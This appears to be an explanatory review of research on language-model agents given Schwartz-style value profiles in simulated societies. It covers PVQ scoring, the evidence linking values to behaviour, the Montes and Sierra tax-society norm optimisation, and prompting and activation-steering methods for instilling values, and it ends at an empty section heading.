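# Language-model agents with assigned values in simulated societies

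## Values, norms and simulated societies: the background

A simulated society of language-model agents is a computer experiment in which many copies of a language model, each playing one member of a community, interact over a series of rounds. Researchers can tell each member what to care about, such as helping those close to it or gaining control over others, and can change the community's rules. They then observe who cooperates, who grows rich, and whether the community survives. Part of the appeal is that if such a society behaved enough like a human one, a government could test a proposed rule there before imposing it on people.

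That is very uncertain. It depends on whether the agents act on the values that researchers gave them and, if they do, on what we can learn about the rule from the outcome. Both questions require some psychology, because researchers in this field usually take their list of values from a single theory, by the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

### Agents and simulations

A language model on its own only takes in text and returns text. A language-model agent is a model that a program runs in a loop. The program sends the model a prompt describing who the agent is, what it can see and what it may do. It treats the model's reply as a choice from a set of actions, carries out that action, saves a note of what happened in a memory, and includes the note in a later prompt. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during a run, so whatever the agent "learns" is stored as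 text.

A multiagent simulation puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's actions change the situation the others face. In the agent-based models that came before language models, researchers coded every agent's decision rule by hand. Nobody writes a decision rule for language-model agents, so their behaviour is richer but harder to explain.

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical simulated society. Twenty-five residents, each running on GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from May 2024), share three factories. Each simulated day, a resident reviews its supplies and recent memories, exchanges short messages with others, chooses an action such as securing a workplace, exploring, giving resources away or attacking, and adds a summary of the day to its memory. Each resident uses roughly one unit of resources a day, and the program removes any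 resident that doesn't have enough. The code doesn't prescribe cooperation or betrayal, and the researchers influence these only through the values they write into the prompts.

An agent's value profile is a description of which values the agent holds and how strongly. Researchers supply the profile in a prompt, as here, or through further training.

### Schwartz's ten values

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations and guides a person's life. People differ in how much weight they give each value. He derives ten values from three kinds of need found in every human group: people's bodily needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and the group's need to survive. Conformity, for instance, is one of the ten because a group holds together only if its members restrain impulses that would hurt one another.

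| Value | What a person who holds it pursues | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself, creating, exploring | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by standards that others recognise | Self-enhancement |
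| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back acts that would upset others or break expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
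| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The rows are ordered around a circle, with the last row next to the first. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can often serve both. For example, someone who works for personal success (achievement) tends to gain authority over others (power). Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Pursuing success is likely to get in the way of helping those who need help (benevolence). Schwartz sums up the conflicts in two oppositions, self-enhancement against self-transcendence and openness to change against conservation.

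The circle lets researchers use the theory to make predictions. If a behaviour correlates most strongly with one value, its correlation with the other values should weaken step by step in both directions around the circle and become negative on the far side. Schwartz's proposal for the European Social Survey (2023) gives the example of adopting new practices such as using the internet, which correlates positively with stimulation and its neighbours, hedonism and self-direction, and negatively with conformity, tradition and security. Researchers can run the same check on a model that has been assigned a value. An agent told to prize power should also score high on achievement and low on universalism, even though the prompt mentioned neither.

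The evidence for the structure in humans is broad. The proposal reports analyses of 210 samples from 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents, that support the ten-way division. Schwartz grants that it is harder to settle whether the list is complete. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought were missing, and the additions fell into the existing ten values. The boundaries between the values are partly a matter of convenience, since the circle is a continuum that can be divided more or less finely. A later version divides it into 19 values. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) reports that 15 of these could be measured reliably in the vast majority of the groups.

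### From questionnaire answers to a value profile

The standard way to measure these values is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The descriptions don't use the word "value", and respondents don't need a theory of their own motives to answer.

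The 21-item version has three items for universalism and two for each other value. GESIS, a German social-science institute, sets out the scoring. The researcher first reverses the ratings so that 6 means "very much like me", then averages the items for each value, and finally subtracts the respondent's own mean over all 21 items. That last step is centring. Two invented respondents show what it does:

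| Value | Anna, raw | Anna, centred | Ben, raw | Ben, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5.5 | +0.5 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Stimulation | 4.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Hedonism | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Achievement | 4.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Power | 4.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Security | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Conformity | 4.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Tradition | 4.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
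| Benevolence | 6.0 | +1.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Universalism | 6.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Mean over all 21 items | 5.0 | | 3.0 | |

Anna and Ben both rate power at 4, "somewhat like me". But Anna gives high ratings to nearly every value, and power is her lowest. Ben gives low ratings to most values, and power ties with achievement as his highest. A researcher who compared only their raw scores would wrongly conclude that they value power equally.

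There is also a theoretical reason for centring. Most choices serve some values at the cost of others, so a person's ranking of the values in play should predict what they choose. Knowing that someone rates benevolence at 5 helps little without knowing whether they rate power at 2 or at 6.

Centring removes a person's mean rating from the data. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that this mean can be meaningful, because somebody who rates every value low may be less guided by values than somebody who rates them all high. Centring also changes correlations considerably. In the meta-analysis Borg and Bardi cite, power correlates with agreeableness, a personality trait, at −0.57 in centred data and at −0.25 in raw data. For agents, the loss matters especially when a model gives every portrait the same answer, because a model that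 always answers "very much like me" gets the same centred profile of ten zeros as one that always answers "not like me at all".

The instrument is also fairly imprecise for single respondents. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports an average reliability for the value scores of 0.57 in the 21-item version, 0.64 in the 40-item version and 0.77 in the 57-item revision. Reliability here measures how closely answers to the items for one value are related, with a maximum of 1. With two items per value, a small difference between two profiles means little.

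A full profile also differs from the instructions that researchers often give models. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) prompt a model with one value at a time, using sentences such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power". Yet they cite research in which up to 53% of people have no single dominant value, so a simulated society in which every agent has one would not be representative of human populations.

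### Norms, and the two roles of values

A norm is a rule that requires, forbids or permits an action, with or without a sanction for breaking it. Norms include both written laws and informal expectations, such as those among neighbours that are backed only by disapproval. A society's norm system is the set of norms in force at one time. Norms concern specific acts or situations, such as what a resident must do with resources beyond a certain amount, whereas a value such as universalism applies everywhere without specifying an act.

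Schwartz points out that values guide both what people do and how they judge actions and policies. A person does both, but in a simulation the agents act and an observer, usually the researcher, judges. These two uses of values are easy to confuse because the same words ("equality", "security") are used for both.

For example, four residents in a community like the one with the factories might hold 12, 4, 2 and 2 units, and all have profiles that put power first. The observer cares about equality and measures it as Zhang and colleagues do, by subtracting the Gini coefficient from 1. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everybody holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one person holds everything. Here it is 0.4, so equality is 0.6. The researcher then adds a norm that any resident with more than six units must hand over the excess, which the other three split equally, and that whoever refuses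 loses their place at the factory. The richest resident has a reason to keep its wealth but a stronger reason to keep its place, so it hands over six units. The holdings become 6, 6, 4 and 4, and equality rises to 0.9.

In this example, the observer values equality but none of the residents do. An observer who cared more about achievement could rate the norm lower based on the same four numbers, because it takes from whoever had done best.

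If all four residents instead had profiles that put universalism first, the richest one might give away its six spare units without any rule. Equality would then reach 0.9 with no norm in force, and adding the norm would change nothing. The same observer, using the same scale, would credit the norm with a gain of 0.3 in the first population and zero in the second. A report that a norm "raises equality" is therefore incomplete unless it states what the agents valued. If the researcher tells the agents to prize equality and then scores the society on equality, a high score may be due entirely to the prompt.

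Researchers use the term "degree of alignment" for a number that measures how far a norm system promotes a given value, computed from the outcomes the system leads to. It is an observer's measure and does not show whether the agents acted on their value profiles.

### How closely people act on their values

People may not act on the values they report, so psychologists have compared these reports with behaviour. They usually express the result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

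Schwartz describes a laboratory study in which 90 participants in Israel divided money between themselves and an unidentified member of their group. The cooperative choice meant giving up the equivalent of €0.20 so that the other person received the maximum amount. Choosing it correlated at 0.38 with benevolence and at −0.37 with power, and the correlations for the remaining values fell in between, roughly in the order of Schwartz's circle of values. Among participants who were above the median on benevolence and below it on power, 87% cooperated. In the other three groups the rate was between 35% and 43%, so high benevolence made little difference unless power was also low. The groups are small, but the result is a clear example of a trade-off between values.

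Outside the laboratory, the correlations are similar in size or smaller. Among 2,849 adults from the Rome region, voting for the centre-right over the centre-left in 2001 correlated at 0.20 with security and at −0.28 with universalism. In a French sample of 1,244, political activism correlated at 0.28 with universalism and at −0.31 with security. The largest of these correlations, 0.38, accounts for about 14% of the variation in behaviour. In the Italian study, values still correlated more strongly with the vote than income, education, age and similar characteristics did, each of which correlated with it at less than 0.08.

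These figures cannot show that values cause the behaviour. Schwartz relies instead on experiments by Verplanken and Holland, which found that reminding people of a value changed their behaviour only if the value was already important to them.

The link also varies a good deal between values. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) reports three studies of everyday behaviour in which stimulation and tradition related strongly to the acts that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure may explain the differences. Where everybody expects people to be helpful, those who care little about benevolence help anyway, so helping doesn't show who holds the value. This explanation fits the money game, where the other person was anonymous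 and benevolence predicted behaviour best, although the two pieces of research also differ in other ways.

The same act can also come from different values. On Schwartz's account, benevolence and conformity both lead to cooperation, but the benevolent person wants to help and the conformist wants to stay out of trouble. An agent's cooperation is therefore weak evidence about its value profile.

An agent that always acted on its assigned values would be a poor imitation of a person. Whether that is a fault depends on the agent's purpose. Someone testing whether a prompt controls a model wants the agent's actions to follow its assigned values as closely as possible. Someone forecasting how citizens would respond to a rule should want the agent's actions to follow its values about as closely as people's do, which is closely for some values and only loosely for others. Perfectly consistent agents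 would probably lead the forecaster to overstate how much citizens' values affect the result.

Norms can further weaken the link between values and behavior, and in a simulation they can do so abruptly. Suppose ten agents are free to share food with a newcomer. Five have profiles that put benevolence first, and five have profiles that put power first. With no norm in force, all five benevolent agents share and one of the others does. The researcher then requires sharing and threatens to expel any agent that refuses, and all ten share. The profiles are unchanged, but they no longer predict who shares. A researcher who looked only at the society with the norm could easily conclude that the value prompts had failed. To find out, they would have to observe the same agents without the norm, or look at acts that the norm doesn't restrict.

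## A tax society simulated without language models

Researchers can assess a norm system by simulation without giving the agents any values. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) does this with a small society of taxpayers, and *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) analyses the same society in more depth. Each taxpayer is a few numbers in a Python program, so a reader can follow every step from the rule to how it is judged. The two values, equality and fairness, belong to the observer. Neither is one of Schwartz's ten values, although Montes and Sierra take from him the idea that values are standards for judging outcomes.

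### The society and its four norms

The society has 200 agents, each with a random starting wealth between 0 and 100. The program ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40, from the poorest (group 1) to the richest (group 5). Ten of the 200 are evaders, who try to skip their taxes every time. One step of the simulation goes like this:

1. Every honest agent pays a share of its wealth into a common fund, at the tax rate for its group.
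2. Each evader pays nothing unless the authority catches it. An evader that the authority catches pays the tax plus a fine, up to everything it owns.
3. The fund grows by 5%.
4. The program pays out the whole fund. Each group receives a set fraction, which its members split equally.

A norm system in this society consists of four adjustable norms, defined by twelve numbers in total. The first norm sets the five tax rates, and the second sets the five payout fractions, which must add up to 1. The third sets the probability of catching an evader, which Montes and Sierra cap at 50% because enforcement is difficult, and the fourth sets the fine.

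### Turning a value into a number

To judge a norm system, the observer needs a function that takes the final state of the society and returns a score between −1 and 1. For equality, Montes and Sierra use

$$f_{\text{eq}} = 1 - 2G, \qquad G = \frac{\sum_{i,j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

where $G$ is the Gini coefficient, $x_i$ is the wealth of agent $i$, $n$ is the number of agents and $\bar{x}$ is their average wealth. (The factory community in the previous section used 1 − G, so the scores aren't interchangeable.) For fairness they use $f_{\text{fair}} = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group. Fairness here means only that evaders finish at the bottom.

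Chance affects both the starting wealth and who gets caught, so a single run says little. The degree of alignment of a norm system $N$ with a value $v$ is the expected score of the final state, which Montes and Sierra estimate by averaging over $m$ runs:

$$\text{Algn}_{N,v} \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f_v\big(s_{\text{final}}^{(k)}\big)$$

Montes and Sierra use 500 runs of ten steps each. They score only the final state, so a society that fared badly for nine steps but was equal at the tenth would get the highest score. They point out that one could score all the states instead.

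A society of five agents, one per group, is small enough to work out by hand. Everyone's tax rate is 20%, each group gets a fifth of the fund, and the simulation lasts one step.

| | Start | Tax due | End, everyone pays | End, the richest evades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 2 | 18.5 | 14.7 |
| Agent 2 | 30 | 6 | 34.5 | 30.7 |
| Agent 3 | 50 | 10 | 50.5 | 46.7 |
| Agent 4 | 70 | 14 | 66.5 | 62.7 |
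| Agent 5 | 90 | 18 | 82.5 | 96.7 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.32 | | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Equality score | 0.36 | | 0.49 | 0.38 |

At the start, the differences between the ten pairs of agents add up to 400. The formula counts every pair twice, which gives 800, and divides by 2 × 25 × 50 = 2,500, so G is 0.32 and the equality score is 0.36. If everyone pays, the fund collects 50, grows to 52.5 and gives each agent 10.5, which raises the score to 0.49. If agent 5 evades and isn't caught, each agent receives only 6.7 and the score stays close to 0.36.

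Suppose agent 5 always tries to evade tax, the authority catches it half the time, and the fine is zero. Half the runs then end at 0.49 and half at 0.38, so the degree of alignment with equality is about 0.435.

The same reasoning can be used to check the results for the full society. Montes and Sierra report 0.34 for equality and −0.59 for fairness when there are no taxes. Wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini coefficient of one third, which gives an equality of 0.33. If the ten evaders are scattered at random, about a fifth of them fall in the poorest group, which gives a fairness of −0.6.

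### Searching for the best norms

Montes and Sierra then search for the twelve numbers that give the highest degree of alignment, using a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on breeding. It starts with 100 random norm systems and scores each one. To choose a parent, it draws two systems at random and keeps the better one. It blends the numbers of two parents to produce offspring, which replace all but the five best systems in the old population. The search stops when a system scores above 0.9, after 50 rounds without improvement, or after 500 rounds. "Optimal" in their results therefore means the best system found before the search stopped, and a better one may exist.

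They ran the search for equality, for fairness, and for both together. The combined score is the product of the two functions, kept negative if both are negative.

| | Tuned for equality | Tuned for fairness | Tuned for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, groups 1 to 5 (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 |
| Payout shares, groups 1 to 5 (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 |
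| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% |
| Alignment with equality | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alignment with fairness | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The norms tuned for equality score 0.95 on it, which means a Gini coefficient of about 0.025, or almost perfect equality. But they do badly on fairness, with only 36% of evaders ending up in the poorest group. In the sample run that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders become the richest members of the society.

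Surprisingly, the norms tuned for fairness use about the same levels of detection and fines as the equality system. The difference is in taxes and payments. They tax the two richest groups, where the evaders who escape detection accumulate, at around 70% and pay much of the revenue to the middle group, which consists mostly of honest agents. They charge the poorest group almost nothing and pay it almost nothing, so evaders who land there stay there. Many honest agents lose heavily, and most of them end up in the lower half of the wealth range. This narrows the distribution, which is why equality comes out at 0.60 even though the norms were not tuned for it. The fairness formula measures only where the evaders finish, so tuning for it can produce a tax code that few people would call fair.

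Another weakness is that the formula uses ranks and ignores amounts. If all 200 agents held nearly the same wealth and the ten evaders each had a penny less than everyone else, fairness would be perfect. Equality and fairness, as defined here, therefore don't have to conflict, and part of the conflict in the table may come from searching for norms that maximise only one of them at a time. When Montes and Sierra searched for the norms that maximise whichever of the two scores is lower, they reached 0.74 on both. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, adapted the tax society and used algorithms that pursue several targets at once. Their norms with the highest fairness score also scored above 0.999 on equality. Their fairness scores are on a different scale from Montes and Sierra's, running up to 7, but the result fits the point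 about ranks.

Riad and colleagues also assign values to the citizens. The richest group, for example, values its own share of total wealth. These values only give the search more targets, and the citizens don't act on them. At one extreme, the search found norms that leave the richest fifth with 99.9% of all wealth.

### Comparing one norm with another

A policymaker usually wants to know whether a new rule would be better than the current one. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) compares two norms by subtracting norm $n_2$'s degree of alignment with a value from norm $n_1$'s, so a positive result favours $n_1$. The degree of alignment is the average change in how desirable the state is, over every step of every possible path, whereas Montes and Sierra score only the final state. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that must always drive slowly stays in a safe state,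 so nothing changes and the norm scores 0 on safety. A norm that lets the car drive fast when it is safe leads to some unsafe states and accidents, and scores about −0.22. The relative alignment of the first norm is therefore about 0.22. The calculation treats all paths as equally likely, and Barez and Torr acknowledge that the formalism still lacks empirical validation.

In the tax society, the equality norms improve fairness by 0.31, from −0.59 without taxes to −0.28. Montes and Sierra describe these norms as neglectful of fairness, but for someone deciding whether to introduce them, the improvement matters more than the −0.28 score.

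Barez and Torr build on Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, where the same subtraction ranks three tax rules in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The rules are no tax, a progressive tax and a flat tax of one third. Two things besides the rules affect the ranking:

- **The definition of the value.** If equality means that the players' total gains should be close, the progressive tax ranks first in every case where one player always makes the same move. If a player only counts its own gains and always cooperates, no tax ranks first and the progressive tax last. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, notes that even income inequality has many competing formulas, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index.
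- **The conduct of the players.** Suppose a player wants equality only if its own gains don't suffer. The three rules then tie, unless the other player always defects, in which case the progressive tax wins. If both players move at random, the rules tie under every definition.

The second point is more serious for anyone who wants to test a policy. A researcher can choose a definition and state it openly, but usually doesn't know how people would behave under a new rule.

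### What language-model agents add, and what they cost

In the tax society, each agent's behavior is fixed in advance. Ten agents always try to evade tax and 190 always pay, whatever the rates. A heavier fine takes more money from the evaders who are caught but deters nobody. Under the norms tuned for both values, the second-poorest group pays 79% and the poorest group 2%, which gives an agent just above the boundary a strong incentive to hide some of its money, but no agent responds to it. Taxes don't discourage work either, because the agents don't work. The only source of new wealth is the 5% growth of the fund, so higher taxes make the society richer.

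Montes and Sierra left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple. They say the model isn't a reliable picture of real tax policy, and they expect the best norms to depend on who makes up the society. Their method would work with more elaborate agents. A programmer could write evaders who weigh the fine against the tax, or honest agents who start cheating once they see others get away with it. Hand-written simulations can also address real policy questions. Osman describes one from the same institute in which policies that experts had classified as hostile to the poor led to greater inequality.

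But the programmer has to think of each reason beforehand. An agent can't resent a tax, find a loophole in it or read it in a way its author didn't intend unless somebody has coded that response. Language-model agents are meant to remove this limit. They receive the norm as a sentence and choose what to do about it, so they can respond in ways the researcher didn't foresee, though their reasons may not resemble a citizen's.

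In exchange, researchers who use language models give up a good deal, most obviously the ability to repeat a simulation many times. Scoring one norm system in the tax society takes 500 runs of ten steps with 200 agents, or one million agent decisions. A search that ran for its full 500 rounds with 100 systems per round would need up to 50 billion. That is feasible when each decision is simple arithmetic. If each decision were a call to a language model, even the first million would be expensive, and most researchers could not afford to search through thousands of norm systems. They would have to test a few hand-picked rules over a few runs.

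Causes are also easier to identify in the tax society than in societies of language-model agents, because researchers can switch norms off in every combination, sixteen in all, and measure what each norm contributes. Montes and Sierra summarise this with the Shapley value from game theory (unrelated to values in Schwartz's sense), which is the average rise in the score when a norm is added to a combination of the others. The equality system scores 0.61 higher than the untaxed society, and tax rates account for 0.50 of that. In the fairness system, payouts, detection and fines each contribute between 0.42 and 0.46, while tax rates contribute only 0.19.

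These figures are easy to misread, but the model is transparent enough for a reader to catch the mistake. The worked example suggests that the wealth gap narrows mainly when the fund pays out, whereas Montes and Sierra infer from the 0.50 that it narrows as soon as the taxes come in. If the five agents in that example pay the rates tuned for equality, their Gini coefficient falls only from 0.32 to 0.315 at collection, and then to 0.21 after the payout. The reduction is attributed to the tax rates because "switching off" the payout norm means replacing it with an equal split, which redistributes about as well as the tuned one.

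Nobody could check a language-model society by hand in this way. If its members became more equal after a tax, the cause might be the tax, the wording of the prompt, or something the model learned about taxation in training.

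## Giving a model a value profile by prompt or by training

Montes and Sierra programmed ten of their simulated taxpayers to evade taxes. A language-model agent has no such decision rule to edit, so a researcher who wants it to value power needs another method. The easiest is value prompting, which describes the value profile in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Researchers can also train the weights further or alter the model's internal computations while it generates text. All three methods have to counteract the model's default values, which are the priorities it shows when nobody assigns it a profile.

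Researchers usually test the prompted or trained model with questionnaires or requests for advice before the simulation begins. These tests measure faithfulness, meaning whether the model expresses its assigned profile at the start of the simulation.

### One dominant value in the prompt

Yehudai and colleagues assign one dominant value at a time and ask seven models more than five million questions. They put two sentences before every question. One names the value, and the other describes it in words based on Schwartz's. A person who values power, for example, cares about "social status and prestige, and control or dominance over people and resources".

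The description seems to matter, since the expected conflicts between opposite values showed up less consistently when the prompt contained only the value's name. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, had even less success with bare names. When they added the name of a value to PVQ items, the names of unrelated values shifted the answers more than the name of the value the item measures.

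The seven models are Flan-T5-XXL (Google, 2022), Mixtral-8x7B (Mistral, December 2023), two sizes of Llama 3 (Meta, April 2024), Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, July 2025) and two sizes of GPT-OSS (OpenAI, August 2025). All are now more than a year old. Each answered the 40-item PVQ and five questionnaires about behaviour and personality. The last column of the table shows how well the links between values and behaviour in the models matched those in humans, with 1 being a perfect match.

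| Questionnaire | What the respondent reports | Human comparison group | Match, average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired charity game | Whether to keep 15 shekels or give them to a partner, in which case a social cause gets another 15 | 46 Israeli business students | 0.78 |
| Donation causes | How likely they are to give to each of nine kinds of cause | 276 Australian and 1,042 American donors | 0.45 |
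| Prosocialness scale | How often they help, share and comfort others | 340 and 245 young Italians | 0.39 |
| Everyday behaviour | How often they did each of 85 things in the past year | Adults and students in four countries | 0.73 |
| Big Five personality | How far 60 statements describe them | 246 Israeli psychology students | 0.64 |

The figures compare models' answers about their values with their answers about what they would do, not with actual behaviour. A model has no past year, so its answer to a question about one is a guess at what a person with the assigned value would report. The charity game involves no real money.

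To simulate a population, Yehudai and colleagues asked each question 100 times per prompt, with some randomness in the replies, and mixed the results in various proportions. One mixture used the unprompted model to represent the 53% of people who have no dominant value. For six of the seven models, this mixture came closest to the human relations among the values, with an average similarity of 0.83, against 0.79 when all ten values had equal shares. For behaviour, equal shares did very slightly better, so the more realistic mixture did not reliably give more realistic results.

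### What a correlation of correlations hides

Each score in the table is a correlation between two lists of correlations. In the charity game, the researchers correlate each of the ten values with giving, once among the human participants and once among the simulated respondents, and then correlate the two lists. The score is high if the values that go with giving in people also go with giving in the model.

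An invented example with five values shows how much this leaves out:

| Value | Correlation with giving, humans | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Universalism | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Security | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Achievement | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| Power | −0.30 | −0.90 | −0.03 |
| Match with humans | | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both models get a perfect score, even though benevolence accounts for 9% of the variation in giving among the humans, 81% in model A and less than 0.1% in model B. Model A would mislead a forecaster for the same reason that perfectly consistent agents would. The score also doesn't measure how much anybody gives, because all the correlations would stay the same if every simulated respondent gave three times as much.

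Yehudai and colleagues' populations are probably more like model A. Their simulated respondents differ mainly in which prompt they received, so hundreds of answers amount to about eleven characters, ten of them with a single overriding value, answering the same questions many times. Some of the human figures are also imprecise. With 46 students, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.15, which is large next to the correlations between values and behaviour that psychologists usually find. The paper's significance tests resample only the models' replies, so they don't account for this uncertainty in the human data.

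The researchers also tried conveying the value without naming it, by showing the model only a PVQ that a value-prompted model had filled in earlier. In another condition, the model saw both this questionnaire and the usual two sentences. The average match was 0.59 with the sentences alone, 0.56 with both and 0.42 with the questionnaire alone, but models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well from the questionnaire (0.68) as from the sentences (0.66), whereas Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 with the sentences to 0.17 with the questionnaire. (The paper elsewhere gives Qwen3 0.68 with the sentences alone and doesn't explain the difference.) Some models apparently infer little from survey answers, which matters for simulations that build an agent's backstory from a real person's answers.

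### Coherence within one conversation

People who rate power highly tend to rate universalism low. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, 2025) tested whether a model's answers within a single conversation show this kind of pattern. Naama Rozen is an author of both papers, so they aren't fully independent. The researchers gave six models all 57 items of the revised PVQ at once, 300 times for each of five prompts, and repeated everything at a second randomness setting. The models were GPT-4 (March 2023), Gemini 1.0 Pro (December 2023), two sizes of Gemma 2 (June 2024) and two of Llama 3.1 (July 2024).

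For each prompt, Rozen and colleagues calculated how the 19 values in the later version of Schwartz's theory correlated across the 300 conversations, then plotted the values on a map with correlated values close together. On the map made from the answers of 53,472 people, the values form a rough circle. The researchers rotated each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible and summed the remaining squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps, so 0 would be a perfect fit.

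| Prompt | What it tells the model | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing beyond the instructions | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Name | A title and a surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and a hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Generated persona | A few sentences that the model wrote itself | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor | A phrase expressing one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" | 0.10 to 0.23 |

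The value anchor gave the best fit, or tied for best, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and randomness setting. Without any persona, GPT-4 ranked obedience to rules first among the 19 values and caring for close others 18th. People on average rank caring for close others first and obedience to rules 16th.

The anchor works because it changes more than the value it targets. In five of the six models, scores fell smoothly with distance from the anchored value around the circle. The anchor's phrases come from a different questionnaire, so the models can't have produced this pattern just by matching words. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports a similar pattern in GPT-4o. Steering the model towards power alone raised its achievement score by 0.49 and lowered its universalism score by 1.10.

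This is good evidence that the models have learned which values go together, but weaker evidence that they can play a particular person. Because the anchors were spread around the whole circle, a population built from them will look circular as long as each anchor raises the ratings of neighbouring values. Each simulated person's ratings then peak at one value and fall steadily on either side, while a real person may well prize both tradition and adventure. The models' default values also affect the results. Although power received the same number of anchors as other values, GPT-4's anchored personas rated dominance over others 2.14 points below their own average, compared with 1.40 for humans.

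### Training the weights and steering the activations

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a chosen set of examples. In *From Values to Opinions* (2023), Kang, Park and colleagues fine-tuned models on value-laden arguments and answers to predict people's opinions and behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate sample replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the one that expresses the value relative to the other. Researchers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, which they can attach or remove.

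Activation steering involves no retraining. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, its activation. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a value. They had GPT-4o write pairs of short texts that are alike except that somebody acts on the value in one and against it in the other. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their activations:

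$$P_V(e) = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot e + b)$$

Here $e$ is the activation, and $w$ and $b$ are what the classifier learns. The value vector $v = w/\lVert w \rVert$ points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest. During writing, the program adds $\varepsilon v$ to the activation, where $\varepsilon$ is just large enough to bring the probability up to a threshold $P_0$:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\text{sigmoid}^{-1}(P_0) - w \cdot e - b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

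Suppose $\lVert w \rVert$ is 2, the threshold is 0.9, and $w \cdot e + b$ is −1, which gives a probability of 0.27. The inverse sigmoid of 0.9 is about 2.2, so the sum must rise by 3.2. The program divides this by $\lVert w \rVert$ and adds 1.6 units of the value vector, which raises the probability to 0.9. It adds nothing if the activation already passes the threshold, or if a separate detector, the gate, classifies the input as unrelated to values.

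The texts in each pair need to match closely. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for texts about security without further constraints, the positive examples were full of words such as "digital" and "financial", so a vector learned from them would partly have encoded those topics. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found that vectors extracted from English also worked on questionnaires in other languages, with moderate losses, which gives some reason to think that value vectors can capture meaning and not just English vocabulary.

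Three human raters judged whether replies from Llama-2-7b-chat (Meta, July 2023) put the assigned value first. A role-play prompt succeeded in 30% to 43% of cases, an earlier steering method in 47% to 52%, and Jin and colleagues' new method in 79% to 87%. The earlier method also garbled about one reply in seven, in one case turning "holidays" into "holays". Prompting may have had low success rates partly because the model was small and old, but Jin and colleagues report that their method also had the highest success rates on most values in newer models, including Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024).

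The method handles only one value at a time, such as security, so it can't yet give an agent a full profile of ten values, which is a serious limitation for simulating a society. In preliminary trials, the researchers had trouble making texts reflect several values with chosen weights. The gate could also cause trouble, since many of the decisions agents would face, such as where to work, don't look like questions about values.

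### Prompting and training compared

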